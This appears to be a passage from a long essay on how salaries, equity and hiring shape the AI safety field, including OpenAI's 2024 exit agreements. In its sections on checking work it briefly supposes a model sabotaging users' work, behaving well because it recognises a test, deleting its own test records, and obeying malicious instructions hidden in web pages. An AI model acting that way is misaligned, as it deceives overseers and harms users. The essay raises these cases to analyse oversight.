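*Why a well-paid nurse is a better nurse* (2006), a reply to Heyes in a nursing journal, takes him to be arguing that hospitals should keep nurses' wages low. In fact, he accepts that hospitals can pay more and claims only that doing so attracts a less suitable mix of people. His critics answer that good pay can also be a form of recognition that attracts good nurses. Fedele (2018), in *Well-paid nurses are good nurses*, adds that the evidence contradicts the predicted fall in quality. The theory shows that low pay could select for commitment, but field trials are needed to test whether this happens in practice.

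### How a field's standards could change

A field with 87.5 mission-minded researchers looks better off than one with 37.5, so people who worry about high pay have to explain why the other 250 would do harm rather than just less good. Their best answer is that researchers also judge each other's work. The newcomers, like existing researchers, would review papers, sit on hiring panels and decide whom to promote.

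Suppose that everyone who accepts the job in the example joins the field, and that a panel of three, chosen at random from the field, decides each promotion. When mission-minded people make up 43 percent of the field, they have a majority on 39 percent of the panels. When their share falls to 26 percent, they have a majority on only 17 percent, even though there are more than twice as many of them.

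The panel's motives would matter less if there were an agreed way to measure good safety work. Researchers in much of machine learning can compare methods by their scores on a shared test, but nobody can yet run the most important test in safety, which is whether a method would control a system much more capable than today's. Some people in the field have warned that careers then depend on impressing others, so a researcher can get ahead by publishing quickly, claiming a lot, coining new terms or using difficult mathematics that proves little. They think this has been limited because most people who consider AI safety the most important problem in the world would not publish something for their career if it drew effort away from better work. People who came mainly for the pay would have less reason to avoid doing this.

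Suppose two researchers are up for promotion. Ravi has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests more often, raising its score on the standard test by ten points. Ana has spent a year showing that the test misses the most dangerous requests. Ravi's result is easier to explain, and his employer can use it immediately. Ana's result means that his score is weaker evidence of safety than everyone thought, and some of the panel may have built their own work on the same test. A panel that mainly wants to know whether the model is dangerous would probably promote Ana, while one that thinks about what other employers will reward would probably promote Ravi. Neither choice requires anyone to be dishonest. If Ravi is promoted, he will sit on the next panel and help decide who else is promoted.

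The choice of topics could shift in the same way. A company has good reason to pay for safety research that also makes its models more useful, and less reason to pay for research likely to show that it should delay a release. Researchers who go where the pay is best will choose the first kind. Students will then choose topics that lead to those jobs, until "AI safety" mostly means the work that frontier AI companies hire people to do.

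Some critics think that more than half of the AI safety field's talent now works at frontier AI companies, and that the companies' incentives have done a lot to shape the prevailing opinion about how hard it is to make AI safe. The figure is an impression, and weighing talent differently could change it. Some of these critics would have preferred existing academic disciplines to take up the problem separately. Those disciplines might have done the work less well, but they would have been harder for companies to influence. Others would like AI safety to have stronger institutions of its own, such as journals or a professional membership. But a company's incentives would also influence employees who joined for good reasons, so a safety field that leaned towards the companies would not prove that high pay had attracted the wrong people.

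Some people also suspect that money-minded staff helped push OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Anthropic, towards capabilities work because it is profitable, though they offer this as a guess. But both companies have enormous payrolls, and product revenue is steadier than gifts from a few donors. That could push their leaders towards commercial work even if every employee were mission-minded.

### Who can afford a low salary

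The most common objection to low pay is that it favours people with private means. Someone with rich parents or a well-paid spouse can afford to work for little, whether or not she cares about AI. Critics of low pay in effective altruism described committed colleagues who could not afford to, because they were supporting children, ageing parents, a disabled spouse or a spouse whose visa did not allow work. A low wage would also turn away Leila, the hypothetical engineer with a mortgage, and admit a wealthy applicant who wanted an interesting job for a few years. Some critics also thought low pay was biased against people over 25, and blamed this for the movement's shortage of experienced managers.

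Opponents of high pay reply that the moderate salaries they propose would cover a family's needs. This partly answers the objection, but an employer in the United States generally can't pay Leila more than a single colleague on the grounds that she has more people to support. The salary has to be high enough for the employee with the most dependants, so it will look generous to a 24-year-old with none.

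One suggestion was to pay the employee 65 percent of the salary and give the other 35 percent to a charity of her choice. The offer would still put off someone who cared only about her own income, because she would see no value in the donation. But it would do little for Leila, who can't use the donated money to pay her mortgage.

The other main objection is that low pay loses the people with the best outside offers. In the example, the 62.5 mission-minded people who decline a $200,000 salary are those who could earn more than $300,000 elsewhere. If outside offers reflect ability, the field loses the more able mission-minded people.

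Those who favour lower pay answer that an offer from Meta reflects how good someone is at building AI systems, and that a person can be very good at that without having much judgement about what could go wrong with them. They also ask whether one person at $200,000 would achieve more than two who are nearly as talented and would work for $100,000 each. And they point out that someone who joins a charity for $200,000 may leave as soon as a company offers $300,000. Charities can't outbid companies that have far more money, so they would do better to hire people who aren't looking for a higher offer.

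Some experience in effective altruism supports this case. Several early employees of the movement's charities had taken pay cuts of well over 70 percent. If the person in the example took a 70 percent cut from her outside offer of $550,000, she would earn $165,000. The job would then be worth $385,000 a year to her on top of her salary, far more than the $100,000 assumed earlier. If many people were like that, low pay would lose few of the most capable people who believe in the work. But these accounts come from people who took the cuts, and mostly leave out people who cared about the work but turned it down for the money.

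## The case that good pay attracts better people

Supporters of high pay want to reach people who cared about the work but turned it down because of the pay. They accept that higher salaries also attract applicants who care less, but they think this does little harm, because employers choose whom to hire and managers can judge much safety work without knowing why someone did it.

### What able people would give up

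*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2013 talk by Dan Pallotta, who campaigns for charities to pay more. Pallotta said that half of Stanford's business graduates earned at least $400,000 at age 38, while heads of hunger charities earned $84,000 on average. He doubted that many of the graduates would give up $316,000 a year to run such a charity.

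The post complains that people in effective altruism had come to treat willingness to work for little as proof that someone suited the job. One respondent to a 2017 survey of the movement's leaders thought higher salaries unlikely to help, since "the most suitable candidates are also the most altruistic ones". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had found that some people needed much more pay than others "even when they buy heavily into the mission". Surveys in 2017 and 2018 also asked organisations which skills the movement lacked. Nobody named people extremely enthusiastic about effective altruism, though a movement made up of enthusiasts was never likely to report a shortage of them. The 2018 answers stressed experience in government, policy, AI and management.

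The economists Julie Nelson and Nancy Folbre made a similar point in *Why a well-paid nurse is a better nurse*, their reply to Heyes. They argued that good nursing depends heavily on technical knowledge, and that a nurse who cares deeply about her patients can still give the wrong dose. They added that if low pay were the way to find people with a vocation, hospitals should rely on volunteers. In the example of 500 candidates, the $150,000 wage comes closest to relying on volunteers. Only 25 people accept it, all of them mission-minded, and none could earn more than $250,000 elsewhere.

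Fedele cites evidence that relatively good pay attracts more able staff. British nurses earn nearly the same wherever they work, so their pay is relatively low in areas where other employers pay well. Propper and Van Reenen found in 2010 that hospitals in those areas had higher death rates after emergency heart attacks, though a shortage of nurses could explain part of the difference. A study of the European Parliament found the opposite. In 2009 the parliament gave all its members the same salary, which raised pay by about 200 percent for the average national delegation, and the members elected afterwards came from less selective universities.

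### Who can take a pay cut

Safety charities are shortest of experienced people, who usually have the most to lose by joining. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, describes the main way into the field as fellowships designed for beginners. Someone with an established career has to resign and take a very large pay cut for about three months, with no promise of a job afterwards. One reader replied that this might be good because it filters for people who are really committed, but then partly withdrew the remark because family obligations would stop even some committed people.

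The earlier example assumed that all 100 mission-minded people could afford to earn $100,000 less. Suppose instead that 40 of them have debts, or children or parents to support, and can't take any cut. At a wage of $200,000, 22.5 of the other 60 accept, but only 5 of these 40 do. Mission-minded people are then 35 percent of those who accept, rather than 43 percent. At $400,000, 25 of the 40 accept, and the share is 24 percent rather than 26. Low pay still gives the higher share, but its advantage shrinks from 17 percentage points to 12. Low pay also changes which mission-minded people the employer gets, because those who can't take a cut are 40 percent of the mission-minded candidates but only 18 percent of the mission-minded people who accept $200,000.

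Low pay also keeps people with poor alternatives. In the example, everyone who takes the $200,000 job just for the pay comes from the bottom eighth of the range of outside offers, and a charity that hires this way may mistake some of them for believers. Staff can also misjudge each other's commitment. A commenter on the labour market post had worked somewhere that emphasized the job's meaning when pay was poor. Colleagues might call one person's job a hobby because her spouse earned well, and consider another truly committed because her electricity had been cut off.

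*Remuneration in effective altruism* introduces a series of posts in favour of substantial pay. A reader objected that it was puzzling that the most competent altruists would want money for themselves. But someone who would give up $100,000 a year for the work, though not $300,000, is hardly greedy.

*Considerations on Compensation*, by a software engineer who donates to safety charities, lists other reasons why people who agree with a mission stay in industry. They may want a house near the office, or savings in case their plans change. Years at a small charity can also make an engineer less employable at a technology company, so they may lose much more than the difference in salary. The engineer makes an exception for organisations that do large-scale machine learning, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because a job there looks good to any later employer. This reason therefore supports higher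 pay at charities much more than at the companies that already pay the most. Those companies' salaries also make hiring harder for charities, since many of their applicants could now get an alignment job at Anthropic instead.

### The hiring step

In Heyes's model, everyone who wants a nursing job gets one, but AI safety employers turn people away. Apollo Research, then a new organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that far more candidates met a reasonable standard than it could hire. It thought its applicants alone could probably staff a handful of new organisations.

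Suppose the employer in the example can see ability, as measured by outside offers, and hires the ablest people who would accept. It has 50 posts and offers $200,000. The ablest who would accept are the 25 mission-minded people with outside offers between $200,000 and $300,000, because anyone else with such an offer would refuse. The employer fills its other 25 posts from people with offers just under $200,000, one in five of whom is mission-minded. That adds 5 mission-minded people, so 30 of the 50 hires are mission-minded.

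If the employer pays $400,000, it first hires the 25 mission-minded people with outside offers between $400,000 and $500,000, then fills the remaining posts with people whose offers are just under $400,000. Again, 30 of the 50 hires are mission-minded, but their outside offers are $200,000 higher on average.

| Wage | People hired | Mission-minded | Share | Average outside offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
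| $200,000 | 50 | 30 | 60% | $220,000 |
| $400,000 | 50 | 30 | 60% | $420,000 |
| $200,000 | 200 | Only 87.5 people accept | – | – |
| $400,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% | $345,000 |

At any wage from $150,000 to $450,000, an employer that hires N people in this way gets 20 + N/5 who are mission-minded, as long as N is at least 25 and enough people accept. With the number of posts fixed, the mission-minded share therefore doesn't depend on the wage within this range. The share fell as pay rose in the earlier table because the employer took everyone who accepted, so a higher wage also meant more hires.

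This suggests that growth could dilute a company's commitment even if its salaries never changed. Anthropic's staff has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. If the people who most wanted to work there joined first, its share of believers would probably have fallen at almost any salary. But the company couldn't have grown this much on a charity's wages.

The wage does matter above $450,000. At $550,000 nobody in the example has a better offer, so accepting the job is no longer evidence of commitment. The 50 most able candidates are then 10 mission-minded people and 40 others.

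### When the result fails

The result depends on the assumptions that an outside offer measures ability at the job, that the employer can see that ability, that mission-minded people are as able as the rest and will all accept the same pay cut, and that the same 500 people apply whatever the wage.

How well the employer can judge ability matters most. If it can't tell the candidates apart and picks 50 at random from those who accept, about 21 are mission-minded at $200,000 and about 13 at $400,000. The hires are still abler at the higher wage, with an average outside offer of $288,000 against $196,000. Real employers can partly judge ability, so they fall somewhere between this case and one where they judge it perfectly. By paying more, they would hire abler staff but a few fewer mission-minded people.

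An outside offer may also measure the wrong ability, as defenders of low pay said of offers from Meta. If skill at building AI systems were unrelated to skill at noticing what could go wrong with them, choosing safety researchers by their outside offers would be no better than choosing at random. The two skills probably overlap a good deal, since safety researchers also have to run large experiments on models, but nobody knows by how much.

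Higher pay also changes who applies. *Considerations on Compensation* predicts that high salaries will attract engineers who have never heard of an organisation but would support its mission if they had. Suppose the publicity adds 500 people with the same range of outside offers, only 20 of them mission-minded. At $400,000, the employer would then get about 32 mission-minded people among its 50 hires instead of 30, even though the newcomers are much less committed on average. This is because the few mission-minded newcomers with offers above $400,000 would accept, while the other newcomers with such offers would refuse. The engineer concedes that some applicants would pretend to share the mission.

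Money may also attract fewer able people than the example assumes. In a 2022 discussion reproduced in *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked why six-figure salaries had not already attracted many clever applicants who cared nothing for AI risk but could prove useful theorems. He said he had never heard of one. Others answered that nobody had really tried to hire such people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety charity, recommended that applicants for research jobs first attend a workshop and several local meetings and post original ideas on its forum. A mathematician with a good offer elsewhere was unlikely to do all that. People in the field have also offered a small number of leading academics more than $500,000 a year, and most of those in machine learning and computer science turned it down. Company pay has risen a great deal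 since then, so a lack of such applicants in 2022 is weak evidence about who applies now.

Higher pay also means that the same budget hires fewer people. A charity with $10 million a year for salaries could hire 50 people at $200,000, of whom 30 would be mission-minded, or 25 at $400,000, all of them mission-minded. Outside offers would average $220,000 for the 50 and $450,000 for the 25. If a person's usefulness is proportional to her outside offer, the two groups are almost equally useful. Kokotajlo guessed very loosely that ability is far more unequal than outside offers are, with the best researchers perhaps 100 times as productive as someone merely in the top 5 percent. If he is anywhere near right, the charity should hire the 25.

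Heyes's model and the example also assume that a mission-minded person gets something from this job that she would lose in any other. Fedele questions this, because he or she thinks nurses mostly value working for an organisation that helps people in need, which they could also do in social work or teaching. Someone worried about AI can likewise choose between Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. If another job serves the mission equally well, she has no reason to accept lower pay here, so in the example mission-minded people are 20 percent of those who accept, whatever the wage.

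She may even think that the other job serves the mission better, since Anthropic also builds the systems she is worried about. If she values that difference at $50,000 a year, she will join only for at least $50,000 more than she could get elsewhere. None of the 100 mission-minded people would then accept $200,000, but 50 would accept $400,000, so a frontier AI company could raise its share of committed staff by paying more. Some people in AI safety seem to fit this description, though it's hard to say how many.

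### Work that can be checked

The other argument is that motives matter little where an employer can check the results. Heyes's model allows for this too, predicting that raising pay does less harm as contracts cover more of the quality of the work. Suppose that a mission-minded researcher does work worth 10 units a year and that an employer can enforce at most 6 from anyone else. If it hires everyone who accepts, the average researcher produces 7.7 units at a wage of $200,000 and 7.0 at $400,000. If better checking raises the 6 to 9, the averages become 9.4 and 9.3, and the employer has hardly any reason to care who is mission-minded.

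Supporters of this view note that money and prestige drew huge numbers of people into machine learning in the 2010s, many presumably for a career, and that progress sped up. Some people who work on alignment have admitted that at first they mainly wanted attention on an online forum. Others think checking alignment research is easier than checking a builder's work, because a reader can go through the whole argument, whereas a homeowner can't see inside the walls.

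A lot of safety work can be checked without knowing the researcher's motives. Suppose a researcher reports that a new training method cuts how often a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in web pages from 12 percent to 3 percent. If he shares his code, a colleague can run the experiment again without knowing whether he joined the company for the shares. He might have tried 20 useless methods and reported the one that happened to look good. If each had a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one would is 64 percent. But a fresh run would probably expose him, and it would take much less work than the original project.

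A decision that a model is safe to release is much harder to check. Suppose a team tests a new model in 400 situations where it could sabotage its user's work, and it never does. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate of sabotage could still be as high as about 0.75 percent, or up to 7,500 acts in a million similar situations in real use. The researcher in charge also has to judge whether the tests resemble real use, whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test, and whether the team has overlooked some other danger. A colleague can confirm that the model passed all 400 tests, but that doesn't answer any of these questions.

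The outcome doesn't settle whether a safety judgement was good, because a company that has no problems in the first six months may just have been lucky. Capabilities researchers find out sooner when they are wrong, because a model either writes working code or doesn't. This seriously weakens the comparison with machine learning as a whole. The same problem affects an argument by Daniel Kirmani, another participant in the 2022 discussion, that gathering very able people and giving them a task generally works, as it did in the Manhattan Project and at Bell Labs. Those scientists also got clear answers, since the bomb would either explode or not.

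Kokotajlo himself thought in that discussion that money works when an employer has an easily measured target, and that otherwise the experts must spend their time reading reports and checking facts. Kirmani suggested checking a random sample of research thoroughly and paying people according to its quality. This could deter careless work without a check on every report. If reviewers examine one report in four, a researcher who cuts corners should expect to lose overall if the penalty for being caught is more than three times the gain from getting away with it. But the reviewers still have to recognise good research. They often can for a reproducible experiment, but in the release case two careful experts might disagree.

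### Gaming targets and leaving problems alone

Even when an employer can measure something, paying people by that measure can make it less reliable, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A company might reward its security staff for each weakness they find in a model. An employee who cares mainly about the reward can report one weakness as five, or look for many trivial ones instead of spending three months on one that might be catastrophic. His manager could check his figures and find them all accurate.

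An employer also can't rerun an investigation that nobody started. Suppose an engineer notices that two days of records are missing from a model's tests. The cause is probably a storage fault, but the model may have deleted them. Finding out would take her three weeks and count towards none of her targets, so her quarterly results will look better if she lets it go. A random check of her reports wouldn't reveal this, because she never wrote one about the missing records. Mission-minded people also overlook things and get tired, but they have a reason to investigate even if no manager gives them credit for it.

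The case for hiring on ability is stronger for some jobs than for others. If an engineer builds a monitoring system to a clear specification, others can test it. But when a scientist decides what a team will study for the next two years, nobody can tell whether the choice was good until those years are over. Some critics of high pay accept this distinction, but add that engineers may not help a field by moving it twice as fast in a slightly wrong direction.

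One of these critics would gladly pay researchers in the Bay Area $100,000 or $125,000 but would not want anyone who insisted on more than $250,000 to have much influence over research directions. He thought curiosity about the problem was enough, even without a wish to benefit humanity. He didn't mind paying $250,000 to someone who would have come for $100,000, but he worried that the higher salary hides which people would not have come for less. Someone replied that the extra money would be worth it just to keep able people from building dangerous systems. The critic answered that this would work only if few others were ready to replace them, which he did not believe. The argument for paying to keep people away from such work is weaker still for a frontier AI company, because a researcher it hires for safety can later move to the team that builds the systems.

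Deciding whether to release a model is the hardest work to check, and it is also where pay could matter most after someone joins. A researcher hired for her ability, or even for her commitment, still has a financial interest in that decision through her shares.

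## The case that money changes people after they join

Some critics of the companies think that people's motives when they join matter much less than how the job changes them. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues this in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), a forum post that tells safety staff at frontier AI companies to quit. She thinks one person who joins a company of a thousand, with investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, won't influence it, and "the influence goes entirely the other way". In 2016 she favoured putting safety people into OpenAI, which was then small enough for them to help set its standards, but she believes that chance had gone by the time ChatGPT succeeded.

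Elmore calls people who change without noticing "frogboiled". A commenter who was undecided about her advice thought her assumptions were worth taking seriously. People underestimate how much money and prestige will sway their judgement and overestimate how much they sway others. Almost everyone believes they influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, which can't be true of everyone.

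Other opponents of these jobs expect a safety researcher to go on doing safety work, but of a kind that helps the company release its next model or gives it an excuse to do so. They don't expect the company to order her to build more capable models, and she might never feel that she had given anything up. If they are right, careful hiring would achieve little, because a company that hired only mission-minded people could still end up with a safety team that mostly served the product.

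Elmore goes further and thinks that anyone who chooses such a job hoping for influence must already be frogboiled. When Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, she publicly accused him of selling out. She returns to the episode in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*. If taking the job proves corruption, nobody who joins can be a counterexample. The weaker claim, that pay and surroundings change people after they join, is easier to examine.

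### What a warning costs a shareholder

Suppose that Leila, the hypothetical engineer whose safeguard failed a test, has $5 million in unvested shares. If news of the failure cuts the share price by 10 percent, she loses $500,000, a year's salary at the top of the range that Anthropic posted for alignment researchers in March 2026. A researcher at the AI Security Institute who reported the same failure would lose no money, because the institute gives no equity.

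Only very bad news would cut a large company's value by 10 percent. At Anthropic's first-day value of about $1.75 trillion, that is a loss of $175 billion. If Leila's report merely delayed a release and cost the company $100 million, her shares would lose about $290. Most warnings therefore have a trivial effect on the value of an employee's shares. The effect is large only when a finding could seriously damage the whole company. Such findings are rare, but companies employ safety staff partly to make them.

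Losing the job would usually cost her more, because she would forfeit the whole $5 million. If she thinks an unwelcome report has a one-in-ten chance of getting her fired, her expected loss is $500,000, the same as if the price were sure to fall 10 percent.

Shares can also give her a reason to speak up. Suppose the faulty safeguard, if nobody fixes it, might cause a scandal that cuts the share price by 40 percent and costs her $2 million. If warning is certain to cost her $500,000, she is better off financially by warning only when the chance of a scandal is above 25 percent. At a 5 percent chance, staying silent costs her $100,000 on average, a fifth of what warning would cost. Many of the dangers that people in AI safety worry about are less likely than that in any one year, or would come after she had sold her shares. Harm to outsiders that never damaged the company wouldn't affect her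 finances.

Employees can reduce their financial stake in a company by selling equity. According to Fortune (2026), Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months and told his former colleagues to sell what they could in tender offers, because the company's valuation might halve. He still had about $700,000 in equity. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September before any of his equity had vested, told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in his previous employer, OpenAI.

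Equity can't explain everything that critics dislike about the companies. Altman has no equity in OpenAI and a salary of about $76,000, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). If he has put products ahead of safety, as some former staff believe, equity in OpenAI was not the reason.

### The cost of leaving

Someone who comes to think her work is harmful may still find it hard to give up the pay. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, calls this "golden handcuffs". It warns that some people don't leave as soon as they think they should, and that pay often rewards staying, at least for the first few years.

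An employee who plans to leave once her equity has vested may never reach that point, because her company can keep granting her more. Suppose that Leila's employer gives her $2 million in new shares every year, that each grant vests evenly over four years, and that the share price stays the same. From the fourth year on, she has $5 million unvested just after each grant and $3 million just before the next. Staying another year would always bring her $2 million on top of her salary. If she decides in January that she ought to leave but waits until July, she earns $1 million from the delay, and in July she could earn another $1 million by waiting six more months.

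Her spending may rise as well. A commenter on Elmore's post suggested that employees live well below their salary and save most of the rest, so that keeping up a standard of living never becomes a reason to stay. The commenter also suggested that they have enough friends outside the company, and announce in advance what would make them reconsider and what would make them leave. 80,000 Hours similarly warns its readers against spending time only with people whose pay depends on the company's success.

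Unvested equity makes it expensive to leave the company but not to change teams. Leila's equity keeps vesting whether she stays in alignment or moves to capabilities work, so it can't by itself explain drift from one to the other. It can explain why people who disagree with a company stay and adapt. Some independent bodies may also hesitate to hire her later if she still holds a financial stake, which 80,000 Hours thinks might worry governments and outside evaluators.

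### Reasoning towards the convenient answer

People who want a conclusion to be true may judge the evidence for it generously while sincerely trying to be fair. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a series of experiments on this. The researchers gave pairs of students the same documents from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Delay cost both sides money, and if they failed to agree, a judge's decision obtained beforehand would set the amount. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for coming close.

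When the students knew their roles before reading the documents, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and only 6 percent of pairs failed to settle. Knowing which side they were on seems to have changed how the students read the evidence, even though they had reason to guess accurately and only a few real dollars depended on the outcome. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the bias, and nearly all of those pairs settled, but telling them about the bias beforehand had no such effect.

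A safety researcher who already owns shares when she reads her company's test results is a little like a student in the experiments who knows her role before reading. The comparison is imperfect because the students were bargaining against an opponent, while she is supposed to judge impartially. But she also has far more at stake than the students' few dollars. The experiments give some reason to trust outside reviewers who own no shares, and to require whoever recommends a release to write down the best case against it.

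One person who was leaving a job to start a small charity described getting offers of work that was presented as important and paid vastly more than they needed. When they imagined the same jobs at their present salary, or without the closeness to power, the jobs lost all their appeal. They were troubled that the offers had tempted them at all. In a separate discussion, a researcher at an alignment group that struggled for money argued that most people can't keep refusing money and status for years. He or she said that people's beliefs shift until the paid work seems justified, and that cleverness just helps them find better justifications. Another researcher disagreed, saying he could probably earn ten times his income in a capabilities job but cared much more about not dying.

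These accounts come from people who mostly stayed outside the companies. Someone who knew a few people doing pretraining work doubted that their jobs had changed them, because they seemed to have thought from the start that such work was acceptable. One had realised at a safety fellowship that they didn't worry about extinction the way the others did. In this person's experience, people who regretted capabilities work usually said they had known they disagreed with the company's leaders but had thought leaving would be worse. That could be self-deception or a reasonable judgement that turned out wrong. The reply was that clever people who had been corrupted would also have thoughtful reasons that are hard to dismiss. If so, conversations with them can't settle whether they were corrupted. A record of what they believed before they joined would be better evidence.

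### When the job changes

People's work can change even if their beliefs do not. OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, just after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". NBC Los Angeles reported that some members moved to other teams. Anyone who had joined to work on the long-term problem then had to accept a different job or leave, and leaving meant giving up unvested equity.

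Money can change people even before their first day. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles. A candidate who has spent weeks on interviews and has seen what the job pays may find the suggestion hard to refuse.

Usually the change is less visible. Suppose that Farid joins a company to build a tool that catches a model's false statements. A colleague uses it to train the next model, which makes fewer errors and also writes better code. The next quarter's targets for Farid's team include the coding score. After two years he spends most of his time on that score, although he is still on a safety team and has never asked to move. Something similar happened to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it largely as an alignment technique, and it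 became a major reason why chatbots sold. 80,000 Hours thinks that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall even when it speeds up the field.

The same thing could happen to a researcher on a modest salary, because a manager would set that researcher's targets too. Farid's $400,000 pay matters once he notices what has happened, because it makes him less willing to object or resign.

### Payment and motivation

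Psychologists and economists have also asked whether payment weakens the wish to do a task for its own sake. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini paid 160 Israeli students 60 shekels each to take a 50-question test. They offered three of the four groups an extra payment for each correct answer, of a tenth of a shekel, one shekel or three shekels depending on the group. Students offered nothing extra averaged about 28 correct answers, those offered a tenth of a shekel averaged about 23, and the two better-paid groups averaged about 34 each.

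In a second experiment, 180 schoolchildren went out in pairs to collect donations for charity. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average, pairs promised 1 percent of what they collected brought in about 154, and pairs promised 10 percent brought in about 219. The researchers paid these rewards, so the charities lost nothing. In both experiments, a small payment led to worse results than no payment. A larger payment raised test scores, but it didn't lead children to collect more donations than the unpaid pairs did.

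Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack, in *A Field Experiment on Incentives for Prosocial Tasks*, tested payment in a real job. A public health organisation in Zambia recruited hairdressers and barbers to sell female condoms, which protect against HIV. The researchers randomly assigned them to a volunteer contract, a small commission, a large commission or a non-monetary reward, a public chart with a star for each sale. The stars raised sales to about twice the volunteers' level. Neither commission had a statistically detectable effect on sales. The researchers also found no sign that money had weakened the sellers' motivation, contrary to the laboratory evidence.

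The stars worked partly because sellers could compare themselves with each other and partly because they cared about the cause. If safety researchers are at all similar, their colleagues' admiration could influence them more than a bonus, and at a frontier AI company much of that admiration goes to people who helped with a successful model. An outsider who earned little could feel the same influence after moving into the company's offices.

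All these payments depended on results. None of the experiments varied a fixed salary, and the nearest thing to one, the 60 shekels each student got for taking part, was the same in every group. The experiments therefore can't show whether someone on $400,000 a year cares less about safety than she would on $100,000. They are more relevant to bonuses, such as one for each weakness a tester finds or for meeting a quarterly target. A company that paid a token sum for each reported flaw might get fewer reports than if it paid nothing.

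Equity doesn't fit the experiments well either, because it rewards the success of the whole company, which Leila's own work hardly changes. A piece of work that added $100 million to Anthropic's value would raise her $5 million holding by only about $290. Her position is closer to that of the students who argued over the motorcyclist's award, because equity gives her an interest in one answer being true.

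### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024 OpenAI used equity to control what former employees said. On 17 May of that year, Vox revealed that departing staff had to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars (summarised in Davies 2024, *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*).

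OpenAI's letters gave people 60 days to sign a general release if they wanted to keep their equity, and in at least two cases the papers expired after seven days. One former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign. The company then told him he would be excluded from future tender offers, which would have left him with shares he couldn't sell. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, those who did sign became personally liable, for life and without limit, for harm they later caused to the company's finances or reputation. A critical blog post could in principle have cost someone more than everything they owned. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed.

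Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who doubted that money would attract able people to alignment research, quit his policy research job at OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement and so gave up his equity. On the forum LessWrong, he guessed that the equity had made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, and said that they were doing fine.

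He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say and was a little scared of media attention. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. Another reader asked whether he might have done more good by signing the agreement he had refused, keeping the money and giving it away. One reply was that nobody bound by that kind of agreement should lead an AI safety organisation or work on policy, so signing would have ruled him out of jobs where he could be very useful.

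Altman replied to the Vox story the next day. Engadget's *Sam Altman is ‘embarrassed’ that OpenAI threatened to revoke equity* (2024) quotes his statement that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and that he hadn't known about the clause. However, his signature appears on leaked papers from April 2023 that allowed the company to cancel the vested equity of people who didn't sign a release. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

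On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the non-disparagement agreement. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most former employees. The wording seems to protect people who had refused to sign, as Kokotajlo had, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees*, it was unclear whether someone in his position would get the equity back.

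The episode shows money buying silence, which is different from changing someone's mind. A person could sign, keep all their doubts about OpenAI and never mention them. The public silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content. Most of those who came under this pressure apparently gave in, but nobody has published a count. Kokotajlo is well known because he refused, so his case is weak evidence of what a typical employee would do.

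### Reasons to take the job anyway

Several people who replied to Elmore thought she had ignored the good someone can do from inside a company. A researcher there has better models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than she would have elsewhere, and can argue for caution when a decision is near or tell a government if something is badly wrong. One respondent thought a recent safety paper from Google DeepMind had influenced the public debate much more than it would have if it had come from an unaffiliated group. Elmore answered that staff keep quiet because of contracts, because they want to stay employable or because their friends work there. She thinks they would achieve more as public critics.

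Elmore and 80,000 Hours also disagree about what would happen if safety staff left. When asked whether their replacements might be worse, Elmore said she expected almost nothing to change at the companies, because they follow their own plans whoever holds the jobs. 80,000 Hours rejects a different argument about replaceability, that harmful work does no harm because someone else would do it anyway. It reasons that a company offers someone a job because it expects them to do it better than the next candidate.

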